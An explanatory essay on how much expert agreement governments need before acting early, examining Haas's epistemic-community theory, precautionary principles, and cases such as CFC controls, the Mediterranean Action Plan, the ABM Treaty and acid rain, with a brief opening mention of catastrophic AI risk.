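# How Much Expert Agreement Early Action Needs: Ozone, the Mediterranean, Climate Change and Catastrophic AI Risk

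## What epistemic communities, consensus and precaution mean

Governments sometimes have to decide what to do about a product or technology while experts still disagree about its effects. Some experts warn of severe harm, others with similar credentials doubt it, and the evidence that would settle the question may not arrive until the harm occurs. Waiting is harmful if the warning is right, but so is acting if it is wrong. Officials have faced this choice over Mediterranean pollution, climate change and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial gases that release ozone-destroying chlorine in the stratosphere and were once common in spray cans, refrigeration and foams. They now face it over advanced artificial intelligence, which some researchers believe could cause mass death or a permanent loss of human control.

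Political scientists have often used the idea of an epistemic community to explain why governments acted early in some of these cases. An epistemic community is, roughly, a network of experts who agree on what causes a problem and want the same sort of thing done about it. Peter Haas (1992) gave the idea its standard form in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of *International Organization*. He wrote that where the evidence is ambiguous and experts have split into factions, politics has tended to settle the issue more than technical merit has. This suggests that experts need to agree to have influence. Whether governments need that agreement to act early is a separate and harder question.

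### Haas's definition

An epistemic community, for Haas, is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy there. Its members may come from several disciplines, and they need not be natural scientists. They have four things in common, which the ozone case can illustrate:

1. Shared values, which give members a reason to act. Example: people alive now should not damage the atmosphere for those who come later.
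2. Shared causal beliefs about what produces the problem and therefore what would reduce it. Example: chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone, so lower emissions mean less damage.
3. Shared tests of validity, the standards by which members weigh evidence. Example: a forecast of ozone loss deserves belief only if the model behind it fits laboratory and atmospheric measurements.
4. A common policy aim (Haas's phrase is "policy enterprise"), to which members apply their professional skill in the belief that people will be better off for it. Example: controls on CFCs.

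The members of an epistemic community set its tests of validity, and outsiders may have no means of applying them. Haas accepts that the beliefs a community shares may therefore be wrong, so calling a group an epistemic community does not endorse it. He thinks that experts' accounts of the world can grow more accurate over time, but his approach concerns the influence of their advice, not its truth. In a footnote he points readers to work on the "cult of the offensive" before the First World War, as a reminder that well-meaning people who share an understanding can still bring about something terrible.

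The definition also does not require members to agree about everything. Haas expects them to argue, often intensely, when new findings come in, and then reach a revised consensus.

The communities in Haas's volume are fairly small, and some of their members are not scientists. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), Haas's study of the ozone case, describes a community of atmospheric scientists and concerned policymakers. A chart based on his account, UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, lists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, who proposed in 1974 that chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone, alongside John Negroponte and Richard Benedick of the US State Department. The inclusion of government officials complicates any claim that the community persuaded the government.

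To find out who belongs to an epistemic community, Haas recommends reading members' early publications, speeches and testimony to legislatures, and looking for names that recur on delegation lists and among the drafters of background reports. In fields that rely on mathematical models, a sharper test is whether people's models use the same key variables and equations.

### How such a community differs from a profession or a campaign

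Haas sorts groups by what their members have in common:

| Group | Values | Causal beliefs | Knowledge base | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic community | Shared | Shared | Agreed | Shared |
| Profession or academic discipline | Not shared | Shared | Agreed | Not shared |
| Interest group or social movement | Shared | Not shared | Disputed or absent | Shared |
| Legislature or government agency | Not shared | Not shared | Disputed or absent | Not shared |

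Haas gives economists as an example of a profession. They share training and methods, but not a common cause. A subgroup such as the Keynesians can be an epistemic community if its members work steadily on a concrete set of projects that follow from their own beliefs. Government agencies differ from epistemic communities in another way, because Haas says they operate largely to preserve their missions and budgets. But an expert who takes a post in an agency may use its leverage for the community's purposes.

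The distinction between an epistemic community and an interest group matters most in a political fight, because each side tends to accuse the other's experts of being lobbyists. Haas distinguishes the two by predicting that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if findings undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on. In the management of whaling, the cetologists (scientists who study whales) formed the epistemic community, the managers of the whaling industry were an economic interest group, and the environmentalists were a lobbying coalition built around an issue. A campaigner against whaling could want exactly what a cetologist wanted, but for reasons that no count of whales would change.

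The test is good in principle but hard to run, because anomalies serious enough to overturn a causal belief are rare, and people can nearly always find a reason to discount the latest one. Haas does have some related evidence. Atmospheric scientists employed by a company held to their scientific beliefs even though these conflicted with the company's immediate economic needs. This suggests that professional belief can outweigh an employer's interest, but not that anyone would abandon a cause once the science no longer supported it.

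The categories are also harder to separate in real coalitions. Several groups of natural scientists allied themselves with the ecological epistemic community in the effort to control pollution in the Mediterranean. Haas notes that they shared some, but not all, of its causal beliefs and policy concerns. An environment minister at the time may not have distinguished between them and the community's members.

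### Agreement on what?

A claim that experts agree is incomplete unless it includes what they agree on. Experts can agree or disagree about the mechanism of a harm (how it would come about), its magnitude (how large or likely it is) and the remedy (what to do). Haas comes close to this distinction when he writes that states must reach some consensus on the "nature and scope" of a problem before they can deal with it together, but it helps to separate the parts more clearly than he does.

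The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* retells a case devised by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A lake seems to be dying, and nobody fully understands why. The authorities could add large amounts of iron acetate to the water. The experts agree that this would do some harm to land animals that drink from the lake, but that the death of the lake would be worse. They disagree about whether the treatment would work. Some think it would save a lake that will otherwise die, some think the lake will recover anyway, and others think it will die whatever anyone does. So the experts agree about the treatment's side effect and roughly how serious it is, but not about whether the treatment is needed or would help.

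Experts who agree on a mechanism can also disagree about the size of its effects, for reasons that have little to do with science. A note in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* describes models that projected ozone levels a century ahead. The projected effects on public health were 90 percent greater when modellers assumed that CFC emissions would grow by 2.5 percent a year than when they assumed 1.2 percent. Two chemists who used the same model and agreed about what chlorine does to ozone would therefore have given a minister very different estimates if they expected different sales of refrigerators and spray cans.

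Conversely, people who disagree sharply about how likely a disaster is may still support the same inexpensive measure, such as better monitoring. A government that asks only whether experts agree about the danger can miss their agreement about what to do.

### Consensus among experts and consensus as others see it

A scientific consensus is broad agreement among the relevant experts on a stated claim, reached by weighing evidence. It is distinct from what politicians or the public believe about it, because they can overestimate or underestimate how much the experts agree.

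Haas's work suggests a reason to expect such gaps. He suspects that outsiders may accept that a community has standards of proof without being able to identify or apply them. He quotes the sociologist Wolfgang Schluchter's suggestion that the trust experts show in one another gives outsiders faith in specialised knowledge. If that is right, outsiders judge the science partly by how the scientists treat each other in public. A few prominent dissenters could then weaken confidence in a claim that nearly everyone in the field accepts, and a show of unity could strengthen confidence in a weak one.

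Haas distinguishes consensus among scientists from consensus among decision makers, and in his account the scope of international policy depends on how far the two coincide. Even officials who understand the experts correctly may respond differently to the same agreed evidence, as Haas illustrates with studies of pesticide regulation, one comparing the United States with Britain and another comparing it with Canada. Officials may also ask for figures on the gravity of a problem to justify a policy of "wait and watch", which leaves the responsibility to their successors.

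Expert agreement does not always favour action. On international commodity arrangements, specialists came to agree that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and efforts to coordinate collapsed. This case counts in favour of the theory that consensus moves governments, even though coordination failed.

### What precaution means in law

A precautionary policy is costly action against a possible serious harm, taken before anyone has established the harm or its cause. The usual slogan is "better safe than sorry", and precaution appeals to people partly because of past cases like asbestos. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by the time scientists had established the link between asbestos and lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

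The preamble to the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer makes only modest use of the word. In the text published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), the parties say they are mindful of the precautionary measures already in force nationally and internationally. They add that measures to protect the ozone layer "should be based on relevant scientific and technical considerations", and they acknowledge a need for further research, but the preamble does not commit them to any new precaution. The wording is firmer in the 1987 Montreal Protocol. In UNEP's text, the parties are "determined" to protect the ozone layer by taking precautionary measures to control emissions, with elimination as the ultimate objective. They tie that objective to developments in scientific knowledge and promise to take technical and economic considerations into account. The drafters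 evidently saw no conflict between acting early and relying on science.

The best-known formula for precaution is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It says that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, governments may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as grounds for putting off cost-effective steps to protect the environment. These conditions limit the commitment, as does the provision that states apply the approach "according to their capabilities". The principle does not rule out other reasons for delay. It sets no minimum for how plausible a threat must be, and it does not mention agreement among experts. Agreement is different from certainty, because experts can all agree that they do not know the answer, or be certain of contradictory ones.

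### Weak and strong versions

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar and persistent critic of the precautionary principle, counted at least twenty definitions of it in *Precautions & nature* (2008). Not all of them are compatible, and he arranged them from weak to strong. He placed the Rio wording at the weak end, among versions "to which no reasonable person could object".

Strong versions demand more, and not all of them came later. *The Paralyzing Principle*, from the Cato Institute, traces their first international recognition to the 1982 United Nations World Charter for Nature, under which activities should not proceed when their potential adverse effects are not fully understood. The other standard example is the 1998 Wingspread statement, by about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists. They held that when an activity threatens health or the environment, precautionary measures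 "should be taken" even if science has not fully established cause and effect. The threat need not be serious or irreversible, and the activity's proponent should bear the burden of proof.

The two versions treat expert disagreement quite differently. Under the Rio wording, a government may not use a dispute among scientists as a reason to delay action, but it may still conclude that a measure costs too much. Once the burden of proof shifts, the dispute counts against the activity, because a company whose experts cannot convince the others has not shown that its product is safe. A small group of credible dissenters could then hold up a technology that most of their colleagues think is harmless.

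Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejects the strong form because it gives no direction. Regulation creates risks of its own, so a rule against creating risks forbids the regulation along with the activity. In the case of the dying lake, the protective measure, iron acetate, will itself harm animals. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the shifted burden as a valuable framework, partly because it tells firms clearly that they must research the risks of what they make. Sunstein's objection is strong against the principle as a universal rule but weaker against a law that requires the maker of a new chemical to test it before selling it, which is closer to what Sachs has in mind.

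These definitions are compatible with several views of how much agreement matters. One, which owes most to Haas, is that shared expert knowledge influences governments, because officials who do not understand a problem turn to people who do and who agree about it. Another is that interests determine whether states and firms act on a warning. A third is that politics shapes what counts as knowledge, so expert consensus is partly a product of the political disputes it appears to settle. Advocates of precaution argue that governments need not wait for agreement when the possible harm is grave enough. Their opponents reply that policy should wait for established evidence, because measures against a harm that never occurs still cost money.

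## The view that shared expert knowledge moves governments

Haas questions the assumption, made by many theories of international relations, that a government knows its own interests. A minister who faces an unfamiliar technical problem may not know whether the country would gain or lose from a treaty, and has to ask somebody. On this view, experts help politicians work out what they want, as well as giving them facts. If ministers in several countries ask experts who share the same account of the problem, their governments may come to want compatible things without any of them forcing the others.

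### How experts gain influence and keep it

Haas describes a sequence of uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalisation. The uncertainty arises when a state's success depends on what other states do, and when the effects of any action are hard to estimate. Officials then need someone to explain how a physical or social process works, what else it affects and what would probably happen if they intervened. Raw measurements or guesses about a rival's intentions are not enough. Haas quotes the social theorist Jon Elster, who thought that decision makers can at most list the possible outcomes, but cannot say how probable each one is.

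Officials do not always realise how little they understand, and Haas thinks it often takes a crisis or shock to make them seek help. Experts can cause the shock themselves when a finding reaches the news and alarms ministers and the public at the same time. Without this possibility, the theory could not explain precaution, because expert agreement could not bring about early action if governments consulted experts only after a disaster.

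Leaders could still choose experts who tell them what they want to hear. Some of Haas's contributors expected leaders to accept only advice that served ends they already had, while others, drawing on organisation theory, expected them to defer to anyone with credible technical advice. Haas argues that a shock makes it harder to be selective, because leaders who cannot tell who their allies will be, or which policy would help them stay in office, do not know which advice is convenient.

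Interpretation is the stage at which advice can change what a government wants. A coastal state may regard its factories' waste as its own business until marine scientists show that currents carry its neighbour's waste to its beaches, which gives it a reason to want a treaty. Experts can also narrow officials' choices by telling them which policies would not work. Haas quotes the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who called the definition of the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power".

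Haas accepts that leaders sometimes consult experts just to justify a decision, or to have someone to blame if it goes wrong. He adds that these experts may still steer policy towards goals the leaders never intended. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. A cynical request for advice no longer counts as evidence against it, so an investigator has to show that the experts changed the policy.

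In the last stage, members of the community take posts in ministries, regulatory agencies and international secretariats. There they can write background papers and brief diplomats, and their assumptions become part of the routine. Organisations seldom reconsider old choices unless a crisis forces them to. Haas gives the example of Norway's oil ministry, which in the 1970s applied its earlier safety rules for tankers to offshore rigs. *Epistemic communities, world order, and the creation of a reflective research program* (Adler and Haas, 1992) concludes that the influence of these communities lasts mainly through the institutions they help to create.

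By Haas's count, 118 countries set up agencies for the environment and natural resources between 1972 and 1982, which created many new posts for environmental experts. He expects experts to have the most influence when a government regulates something for the first time, because its officials have few settled opinions about it.

### The Mediterranean Action Plan

Haas developed this account in his work on the Mediterranean, where governments began to cooperate before they knew much about the pollution. In the early 1970s, many people feared that the sea was dying. Attention centred on oil, which people could see on the water and the beaches. Pollution from the land was less visible. Kütting (2000) notes in *Distinguishing Between Institutional and Environmental Effectiveness in International Environmental Agreements* that researchers had not studied it well enough for the first agreements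 to cover it.

UNEP, then only a few years old, brought the coastal states together. In 1975 they adopted the Mediterranean Action Plan, a programme of research, environmental planning and law that became the model for UNEP's plans for other seas. The legal part followed in 1976 with the Barcelona Convention, which listed the main kinds of pollution and left the rules to separate protocols. The states agreed two protocols at the outset. The first prohibited ships and aircraft from dumping certain substances and required permits for others, and the second committed states to cooperate after oil spills and similar emergencies.

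The scientific part was a monitoring and research programme called MED POL. Frantzi (2007), in *Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, dates its first phase to 1975–1980 and its second, on long-term monitoring, to 1981–1990. National research institutes took part, and UNEP helped fund the work, especially in the early years. Laboratories in the poorer countries received equipment and training. This also mattered politically, because a government on the southern shore could now get measurements from its own scientists instead of having to trust French or Italian ones.

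MED POL's reports showed that most of the pollution came from land. In 1980 the states signed a third protocol, which covered coastal outfalls, rivers, runoff and pollution carried through the air. It was more intrusive than rules on dumping, which mostly affect ships, because it affected each country's own factories, farms and sewers.

Algeria is the most striking case of a government changing its position. Its president, Houari Boumediene, said in the early 1970s that he opposed improving the environment if it meant less bread for Algerians. Algeria later supported the Plan and came to treat coastal pollution as a problem of its own. Haas (1989), in *Do regimes matter?*, attributes such changes to a group of experts who gained standing at home and allies abroad through the Plan, and then turned their governments towards new objectives. His 1990 book, *Saving the Mediterranean*, covers this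 at greater length.

In Haas's account, the Plan empowered the experts, who then changed national policy. That makes the case good evidence that experts can strengthen an agreement and get governments to carry it out. It is weaker evidence that expert agreement produced the original decisions of 1975 and 1976, when many of these experts did not yet have much power at home. Experts in UNEP and some of the governments helped design the Plan, but governments agreed to it while the main facts about the pollution were still unknown. At first they agreed mainly to investigate, and to cooperate on the sources they already knew about.

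### The comparison between countries

A government might have changed its mind without help from experts, so Haas recommends comparing countries where experts were active with countries where they were not, and comparing each country before and after they became active. He also recommends tracing what the experts did, identifying the policies they ruled out and considering other explanations for the result.

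The Mediterranean suits this method because the coastal states had the same treaty and secretariat and could read the same scientific reports. Haas found that governments supported the Plan more strongly, and took pollution control more seriously, where members of the community had gained access to the administration, as in Algeria and Egypt. Support was weaker where marine scientists remained outside government. If the treaty or the published science had been enough, access should have made little difference. Algeria also allows a comparison over time, since it was hostile before its experts gained influence and supportive afterwards.

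This is the best evidence for the theory, but the countries differed in other ways too. According to Frantzi, three states in the north-west were highly industrialised, while several in the south and east were developing countries. In some Mediterranean countries tourism contributed around 30 percent of national product, which gave their governments an economic reason to want clean beaches, whatever marine biologists advised. A government already worried about pollution might also have been more likely to appoint marine scientists. Their access would then be partly a result of the change it is supposed to explain.

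Haas's own figures on the spread of environment agencies raise a similar problem. Well over a hundred countries set them up in a single decade, so Algeria might have done so without the Plan. This wider trend less easily explains why Mediterranean governments' support varied with the experts' access, so the comparison is still some evidence that the experts mattered. But with so few countries, it cannot separate the experts' effect from everything else that made a government receptive to them.

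### Persuasion, money and European rules

An obvious alternative explanation is that governments supported the Plan for the money and equipment. A poor country that joined MED POL got better laboratories, and its officials could value these without accepting the experts' theory of marine pollution. Adler and Haas partly concede this in a note on the Mediterranean, where they say that the community created an agenda rich enough for other groups to benefit from supporting it. They credit the experts with building a coalition that included people they had not convinced. That is fair, but it means that a government's support for the Plan does not by itself show that the experts had changed its beliefs.

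Equipment gives a government a good reason to attend meetings and let its institutes collect samples, but a weaker one to accept controls on domestic industry, which could easily cost more than a laboratory is worth. Large-scale lending also came too late to explain the early changes. The World Bank and European Investment Bank's *The Environmental Program for the Mediterranean* (1990) set out a joint framework for turning environmental priorities into policy, with support from the European Community and the United Nations Development Programme. Governments had already adopted the protocol on land-based pollution in 1980. The banks' money may have helped them carry out their promises in the 1990s, but it cannot have persuaded them to make those promises.

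European law is a stronger rival explanation in the north. Kütting reports that the drafters of the 1980 protocol took its list of substances from European Community legislation and from similar rules for the north-east Atlantic. France and Italy were already members of the Community, so much of what they promised in the Mediterranean matched what they were doing elsewhere, and the experts behind the Plan can take less credit for those promises. But Community law did not apply to Algeria or Egypt, whose support most needs explaining. Shared knowledge, helped by the money, probably made more difference on the southern shore than on the northern one.

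### What happened to the sea

The governments cooperated, but it is much less clear that their cooperation made the water cleaner. Kütting calls the Plan a political success but says that environmental improvement did not match it. The 1980 protocol set no emission limits or deadlines, and said that the parties should progressively adopt guidelines.

She also finds a gap in the first protocols, which covered only dumping and accidents. Oil was the designers' main concern, and tankers routinely discharged it when loading and unloading. MARPOL, the international convention on pollution from ships, did prohibit such discharges in the Mediterranean, which makes the omission easier to understand, but not every coastal state had joined it.

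The pollution data do not settle the argument. Frantzi's evidence includes mercury in seabream, measured by a research centre in Haifa, and industrial chemicals called PCBs in red mullet, measured by one in Madrid. Results from individual centres are weak evidence about a whole sea, and it is hard to know what they would have been without the Plan. The population of the Mediterranean countries grew from 246 million in 1960 to 450 million in 1997, so even if the water was no cleaner in 1997, it could have been cleaner than it would have been without the Plan. The sea also takes something like 80 years or more to renew its water. Frantzi concludes that the environmental effect of such agreements is hard to measure. Using environmental and political criteria together, she judges the Plan less effective overall than it was in its early years.

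Haas can reply that his theory is about what governments do, and that a polluted sea does not show that experts lacked influence. In a later essay, *The Enduring Relevance of International Regimes*, he argues that international agreements have transformative effects, partly because they bring in new groups with their own causal beliefs. Kütting thinks this standard is too easy to meet, since any change from before the agreement can count as success. Both have a point, but Kütting's matters more for judging whether expert agreement prevents harm. Mediterranean experts could agree on where the pollution came from while governments remained free to decide how much of it to stop.

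### Nuclear arms control and an event that had not happened

Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, studies a community of American arms control experts concerned with nuclear war between the superpowers. Unlike the Mediterranean scientists, who could take samples, these experts had no such war to study, so they worked from abstract models and theories of how one might start. Adler argues that these models shaped what political leaders expected. Because the models were technical and seemingly scientific, developing them was left to the experts.

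One of the community's central ideas was that missile defences could make war more likely. A superpower that could shoot down most of the missiles that survived its own first strike might be tempted to strike first in a crisis. Its rival, fearing this, would build more missiles to get through the defences, or might decide to launch early. Each side could therefore be safer if both agreed to leave themselves open to retaliation. The idea was counterintuitive, and no one could test it by observing nuclear wars with and without missile defences.

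In Adler's account, the American government chose these ideas as its basis for negotiation, the ideas spread to the Soviet Union, and the two governments wrote them into the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited missile defences. Adler also describes the physicist Leo Szilard as influential, although he was an outsider to government and to RAND, the research organisation where much nuclear strategy originated. Szilard influenced people who had an impact on political decisions.

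This case is more useful than the Mediterranean for the question of early action, because it suggests that experts can build enough agreement to guide policy on a catastrophe that has never happened, using only models of how it would come about. It doesn't show that the models were right. The treaty by itself also doesn't show that Soviet leaders had learned from the Americans, since both governments had an interest in avoiding the cost of a race in missile defences. Adler bases his claim on tracing how the ideas spread.

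Later cooperation between the two countries was less durable. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a thesis from American University, examines the role of the same kind of expert network in US–Russian nuclear programmes of the 1990s. Many of these programmes showed promise but eventually faltered, and observers have often blamed high-level politics and changing national interests. Institutions may preserve the experts' influence, but only while governments are willing to maintain those institutions.

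### When the experts are divided

Haas notes that politics tends to settle an issue when experts have split into factions, which limits his own theory. He says this in a survey of earlier research on scientists in government, much of which found that they had only slight and temporary influence. He adds that a shared faith in the scientific method neither guarantees that scientists will stand together nor protects them from pressure by the institutions that employ them.

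Haas describes a tendency, and he does not say that governments fail to act when experts are divided. Politics can settle such a dispute for or against precaution, since a president can appoint members of whichever faction shares the president's view on regulation. Haas's theory does not explain the resulting decision, because officials are no longer learning their interests from experts who agree.

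What the factions disagree about also matters. Adler found that the arms control community was really several factions, which shared common ground against intellectual and policy rivals. They agreed on some propositions about how a nuclear war could start and what would make one less likely, and that was enough. A split over whether missile defences were dangerous would have done much more damage than a dispute about the details of a treaty. Cross (2013) argues in *Rethinking Epistemic Communities* that these communities vary in influence, and that their internal dynamics help to explain how strong or weak they are.

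Even united experts may fail if the stakes are high enough. Haas's special issue includes a study by John Ikenberry of the economists who helped shape the Anglo-American settlement after the Second World War. Haas concludes from it that experts could reach agreement only in areas "removed from the political whirl". He also accepts that the distribution of power between states strongly affects how far governments follow expert advice. Adler's case does not fit any simple version of this limit, since few subjects were more political than nuclear weapons. A shared model of the danger still gave the two governments something to negotiate about, though neither could know whether the model was true.

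## The views that interests decide and that politics shapes knowledge

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also fits an explanation in which experts hardly matter, because both superpowers stood to gain from it whatever their strategists believed. Some political scientists explain environmental treaties in the same way. They expect governments to act on a danger when it threatens them badly and is cheap to prevent. In Haas's account, experts reach agreement and then take it to officials. Other scholars question this because they think politics already affects what the experts agree on.

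### Exposure and cost

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (1994), in *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy*, gave the argument from interests a form that others could test. They classify countries by ecological vulnerability (how much damage the pollution does there) and abatement cost (what the country would have to spend to reduce it). They measure the cost as a share of national income, so the same bill counts for more in a poorer country. This gives four groups:

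| | Low vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Low abatement cost | Bystander | Pusher |
| High abatement cost | Dragger | Intermediate |

Pushers should demand the strictest rules, because they have much to gain and little to pay. Draggers should resist. Bystanders have low costs but little to gain, and intermediates have much to gain but high costs, so both should fall in between. A country can also change groups. For example, an intermediate becomes a pusher if engineers find a cheap substitute for the polluting product.

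Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (2002) report in *National Self-interest* that their predictions were largely correct for ozone, although West Germany, classed as a dragger, and the United States, classed as an intermediate, fitted less well. But on acid rain in Europe, only the pushers behaved as predicted. The other three groups mostly did little about their sulphur emissions in the 1980s and early 1990s, so the distinctions between them explained almost nothing.

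They also describe a test by Ian Rowlands, who applied the scheme to climate policy in 24 countries. He predicted whether each country would promote an agreement, resist one or stay passive, and he was right about 11 of them. This is weak support for the scheme, because someone guessing at random among the three responses would get about eight right on average, and 11 or more about one time in seven.

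Some critics would explain countries' policies by cost alone, leaving out vulnerability. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta reply that it would then be hard to explain why any country pays for expensive measures. They cite West Germany, which changed its policy on acid rain in the early 1980s, when Germans learned how badly acid rain had damaged their own forests.

The example also supports Haas, because learning about the damage changed German policy. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta accept that decision makers respond to the vulnerability they perceive, and that science informs this perception. Even their ozone classification relies on what officials knew in the early 1980s, before it was clear that the ozone layer was thinning most near the poles. A country's interests, as they measure them, therefore depend partly on what scientists have told it. But if two governments have the same information, Sprinz and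 Vaahtoranta still expect their responses to differ according to exposure and cost, while Haas expects them to differ according to how much access the experts have.

A finding from Yasuko Kawashima's study of five industrialised countries fits poorly with both views. The experts interviewed said that political leaders had been decisive in the Netherlands, Germany and Japan. These leaders pushed for lower emissions regardless of the scientific evidence or the cost.

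### Treaties that change incentives

Governments that accept the science and would gain from a treaty may still do nothing, because each would rather the others paid. Suppose ten countries share a pollution problem. Reducing emissions costs a country 5 and brings a benefit of 1 to each of the ten, including itself. If all ten reduce emissions, each pays 5 and receives 10. But a country that acts alone pays 5 and receives 1, and a country that drops out while the others continue saves 5 and loses 1. More research would not help, since the countries already agree on the figures.

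The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that treaties succeed when they change these incentives. In the example, a country gains 4 by staying out, so it does better to join if members restrict trade with outsiders and it would lose more than 4 as a result. Payments can also lead countries with high costs to join, and Sprinz and Vaahtoranta suggest that rich countries use them to change the preferences of poorer ones. *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* (Gareau 2010) argues that the phase-out of CFCs owed much to the economic opportunities it offered, and contrasts it with the delayed phase-out of the pesticide methyl bromide under the same treaty.

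On this view, expert agreement may be necessary for a good treaty but is far from sufficient. A country's signature is not reliable evidence of success either. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta expect a dragger that signs to comply very little. It may have joined to obtain money or to influence later negotiations. They expect a pusher that stays outside, perhaps because it finds the rules too weak, to do much of what the treaty requires anyway. They had not yet tested these predictions, but the predictions are a reason not to measure experts' influence by counting treaties.

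Experts who want a treaty therefore have to deal with people who do not share their beliefs. Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, summarises James Sebenius's argument in Haas's special issue that the people who already believe the experts are a "natural coalition" and must bargain with others to form a "winning coalition". Sebenius (1992), in *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation*, also objects to treating cooperation as something that either happens or does not. For example, two governments may agree about what is polluting a river but argue over who pays for the treatment works, and may then sign an agreement that leaves both worse off than another they could have reached. A scholar who records only that they cooperated misses both the dispute over money and the better agreement.

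Sebenius's point is easy to accept, but it weakens Haas's distinction between experts and lobbyists. If atmospheric chemists win by offering concessions to manufacturers, their success is partly evidence of their bargaining skill. Sebenius's point also raises the question of what happens to experts' own beliefs once they depend on allies, which Dunlop says researchers have yet to answer.

### Politics in the making of knowledge

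Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology studies, uses the term "co-production" for the idea that societies develop their knowledge of the world and their ways of governing it together. For example, a government that wants to regulate a chemical by setting a safe dose pays for tests that can produce such a number and appoints committees to decide which tests count. Toxicologists then learn to ask what dose is safe, and courts and companies come to rely on the answer. Even if the toxicologists have not invented or distorted anything, their agreement is partly a product of the government's decision to regulate in this way, so it cannot be treated as an independent cause of that decision.

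Several cases in Dunlop's literature review support a modest version of this idea. Officials assembled the economists behind the postwar Anglo-American settlement. European leaders appointed the Delors Committee to work out how to achieve monetary union, a goal they had already chosen. A survey of nuclear scientists in the United States and the European Union found that their policy preferences varied with their country and their place on the left-right political spectrum.

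The most telling case is Dunlop's own research on growth hormones for livestock and a biotechnology product that raises milk yields. Expert communities in Europe and the United States interpreted the same evidence differently, and policymakers used their interpretations to justify different policies. This suggests that the evidence alone wasn't enough to produce agreement. But it doesn't show that politics shapes every scientific claim equally. The nuclear scientists' politics, for example, affected which policies they preferred, which is much less surprising than if it had affected their physics.

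Karen Litfin's *Ozone Discourses* (1994) gives a more specific account of how politics shapes knowledge. It emphasises the role of "knowledge brokers", who translate research for policymakers who lack the time or training to read it. Brokers decide what to stress and how to frame it. One might tell a minister that a chemical will do little damage for 20 years, and another that the damage will be irreversible by the time anyone can see it. Both statements could be accurate summaries of the same model, but they suggest opposite policies.

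According to a review of Litfin's book, India Environment Portal's *Science backs the politically correct* (1995), she argues that scientists' ability to persuade depends on the strength of competing framings of the issue, not on their institutional position. Researchers could test this against Haas's expectation that experts gain influence by taking government posts. Litfin's theory implies that a scientist in the ministry can lose to a campaigner outside it who frames the problem better.

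Litfin's theory is hard to test, because it is easy to decide afterwards that the winning side had the better frame. A proper test would have to predict, before officials made up their minds, which frame would persuade them. Few people have tried this, perhaps because political scientists and scholars of science and technology have studied expertise in what Christensen calls "parallel monologues". Emanuel Adler, who helped develop Haas's approach, has since accepted part of the criticism. In Faculti's *Epistemic communities of practice* (2023), a summary of his later work, he describes the original research programme as pioneering but incomplete, because it neglected how knowledge relates to power and practice.

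### What each view predicts

When experts agree and action is cheap, all three views lead us to expect governments to act, so a success in those conditions cannot show which view is right. The other combinations are more useful:

| | Shared knowledge | Interests | Politics shapes knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts agree, action is costly | Governments act where the experts have access to officials | Governments delay, unless they are badly exposed or a treaty changes their incentives | Opponents challenge the consensus or its relevance, and the better frame wins |
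| Experts are split, action is cheap | No clear prediction, because politics settles the issue | Exposed governments act anyway | Governments act if brokers present the uncertainty as a reason for care |
| Experts are split, action is costly | Governments are unlikely to coordinate | Most governments do nothing, and draggers cite the split | Each side promotes its own experts, and early action needs an unusually persuasive frame |

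The second row matters most for precaution, because if governments often take cheap measures while experts are still arguing, early action does not require agreement. But the prediction from interests is less certain than it looks, because experts who disagree about whether a harm exists also disagree about how exposed each country is, and officials can choose the estimate that suits them.

Scientific agreement does seem to have mattered for cholera. Cross, drawing on work by Jeremy Youde, says that scientists long disagreed about whether a microbe or foul air caused the disease. They reached a consensus in the late 1890s, and governments could then adopt international sanitary guidelines for the first time. Exposure alone cannot explain the timing, because countries had been badly exposed to cholera for decades. A change in the cost of controlling the disease might explain it, since a government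 that knows the cause can use narrower measures.

### Cohesion and learning

Later scholars tried to repair Haas's theory by explaining why some expert communities have more influence than others. Cross's main hypothesis is that cohesive communities are more persuasive. She would measure cohesion by how members are selected and trained, how often and how well they meet, and whether they share professional norms and a common culture. Cross thinks relationships among members matter even more than the shared beliefs and expertise in Haas's definition, because people who trust one another can start out disagreeing and still reach a common position.

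Cross's examples come from the European Union, where senior military officials sometimes receive firm instructions from their capitals that conflict with what their colleagues have already agreed. The officials often stay away from the meeting and send a deputy to read the instructions out. This is good evidence that belonging to a group can weaken loyalty to a government's position, but weaker evidence that cohesion changes policy, a question Cross leaves to comparative research. Cohesion also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because friends who meet often can talk each other into a mistake.

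Expert communities rarely take part in the final decision, so Dunlop suggests that the theory should explain what decision makers learn from them instead of whether a treaty follows. She distinguishes control over means, the knowledge that informs a policy, from control over ends, the policy's objectives. Experts on the Mediterranean had a great deal of control over both, which Dunlop regards as an extreme case. The Delors Committee supplied the means after politicians had chosen the end. Officials can therefore learn from experts how a harm arises without accepting the remedy the experts want.

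Policymakers may also have different reasons for learning from experts. Some want better policy or come to share the experts' values. Others want political advantage or the authority that experts lend to a decision, and some follow trusted advisers out of habit. These reasons can change. In the growth hormone case, European Commission officials began by using their experts strategically and were later socialised into the experts' way of thinking. This supports Haas's suspicion that leaders who consult experts cynically can end up taking positions they did not intend to take.

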